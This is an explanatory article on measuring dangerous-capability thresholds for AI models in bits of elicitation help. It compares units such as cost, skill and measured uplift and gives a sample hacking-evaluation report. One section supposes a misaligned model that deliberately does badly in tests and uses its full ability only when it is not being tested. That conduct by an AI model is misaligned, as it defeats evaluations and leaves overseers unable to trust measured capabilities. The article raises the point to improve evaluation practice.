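A criminal group may be able to produce only a few pages of original help, but an intelligence agency could produce nearly 500 pages, or a million bits. With that much help, older tools might also be enough for many tasks, and the threshold would no longer distinguish a dangerous new model from a harmless one. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but might not match a state, whose abilities are secret and so hard to estimate.

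A policy could have several thresholds, each with a b and t for a different attacker. For a state, the policy would do better to measure how much help, time or money the new model saves. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that states may prefer to pursue their goals directly unless a model offers new abilities or large enough savings. A saving of 50,000 bits might be decisive for the criminal group but barely matter to an agency with hundreds of specialists.

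### When nobody is supplying the help

Evaluators use elicitation to estimate two limits. One is how much people could get out of a model by prompting it, training it or building software around it. The other is what the model might do in ordinary use, when no one is trying to make it dangerous. The draft threshold is designed for the first limit.

For misuse, an evaluator can compare the testing team with the likely attackers. A team with more skill, more time and the same tools will probably find most of what the attackers would find. For a model that acts on its own, there is no attacker to compare with, and it is unclear what b should be. A programming agent might read a million tokens a day, or about 3.2 million bits, which is 320 times the b for the criminal group. Nearly all of this text would be irrelevant to any dangerous task, but nobody knows in advance which part might matter.

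The input needed to elicit a capability could also be tiny. Suppose a misaligned model deliberately does badly in tests and uses its full ability only in real work. The only input it needs is 1 bit indicating whether it is being tested. The ability is already in the weights, but the evaluator may not know how to imitate real work convincingly enough to elicit it.

Fine-tuning might still bring the ability out. Barnett and Thiergart warn that it fails for attack methods no human has discovered, because nobody can write training examples of them. A misaligned model might use abilities that the evaluators never found.

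Crossing the threshold is still informative here. A model that can carry out an attack after a one-line instruction needs hardly any help from an attacker, so its own motives and the company's controls matter a great deal. But a model's failure with 10,000 bits of human help doesn't show what it could do alone over a month with access to the company's files and computers.

### Thresholds in other units

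A policy could also set its limit in money, skill or measured uplift, meaning the improvement in people's results when they have the model. The table shows how each might describe the same hacking result, with invented figures:

| Unit | Possible result | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits and computation | 5,600 bits and 100 chip-hours | Others can check how much the help could have supplied | Leaves out skill and the cost of finding the help |
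| Cost | $300 of computing and three days of an expert's time | Matches an attacker's budget and includes data and staff | Changes with prices and can collapse after a leak |
| Skill level | A programmer with no security training can run the attack | Easy to connect with a threat scenario | Vague, and doesn't limit the help |
| Measured uplift | 30% of novices succeed with the model and 2% without it | Includes the mistakes and judgment of real people | Slow, expensive and often imprecise |

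Measured uplift is the closest of these to the harm a policy is trying to prevent. For biology it is probably the best choice, since no program can check whether a laboratory protocol works. But the trial by Hong and colleagues took a summer and still left it unclear whether the models helped with the main tasks. A company can't repeat such a trial for every new version of a model.

A threshold in bits works much better for hacking, because a checker can score thousands of attempts automatically. A policy writer still has to assume an attacker's skill level and budget to choose sensible values for b and t. The number of bits would then indicate whether the success came from the model or from help that attacker couldn't have supplied.

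### What an evaluator could report now

Evaluators don't have to wait for companies or regulators to agree on a threshold, because a model's token probabilities and the training log already give the necessary lengths. A report on the hacking test could contain these entries, some of them invented for the example:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task and scoring | 100 new exercises, scored by whether the code is correct |
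| Model version | Released weights, before any fine-tuning |
| Free tools and data | Standard test scripts, the public checker and the public collection of flawed programs |
| Prompt | 250 tokens, 800 bits |
| Training data | 40 solutions, 4,800 bits; 34,800 bits if the flawed programs count |
| Selection | Best of 16 attempts, chosen by the public checker |
| Computation | 100 chip-hours for training and all attempts |
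| Search for the help | 64 prompts tried on separate exercises; three days of one expert's time |
| Timing | Prompt and training data fixed before the exercises existed |
| Score | 62%, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 71% |
| Scores with less help | 4% with none, 35% with the prompt, 57% with the prompt and 10 examples |
| Same help with the baseline tools | 3% |

The scores with less help are particularly useful because readers may disagree about what an attacker could supply. A reader worried about a novice with a copied prompt can use the 35% score, and one worried about a group that can fine-tune the model can use the 62%. If another team later reaches 60% with 1,500 bits, it can publish that length and score and show the prompt privately to the company or a regulator for checking.
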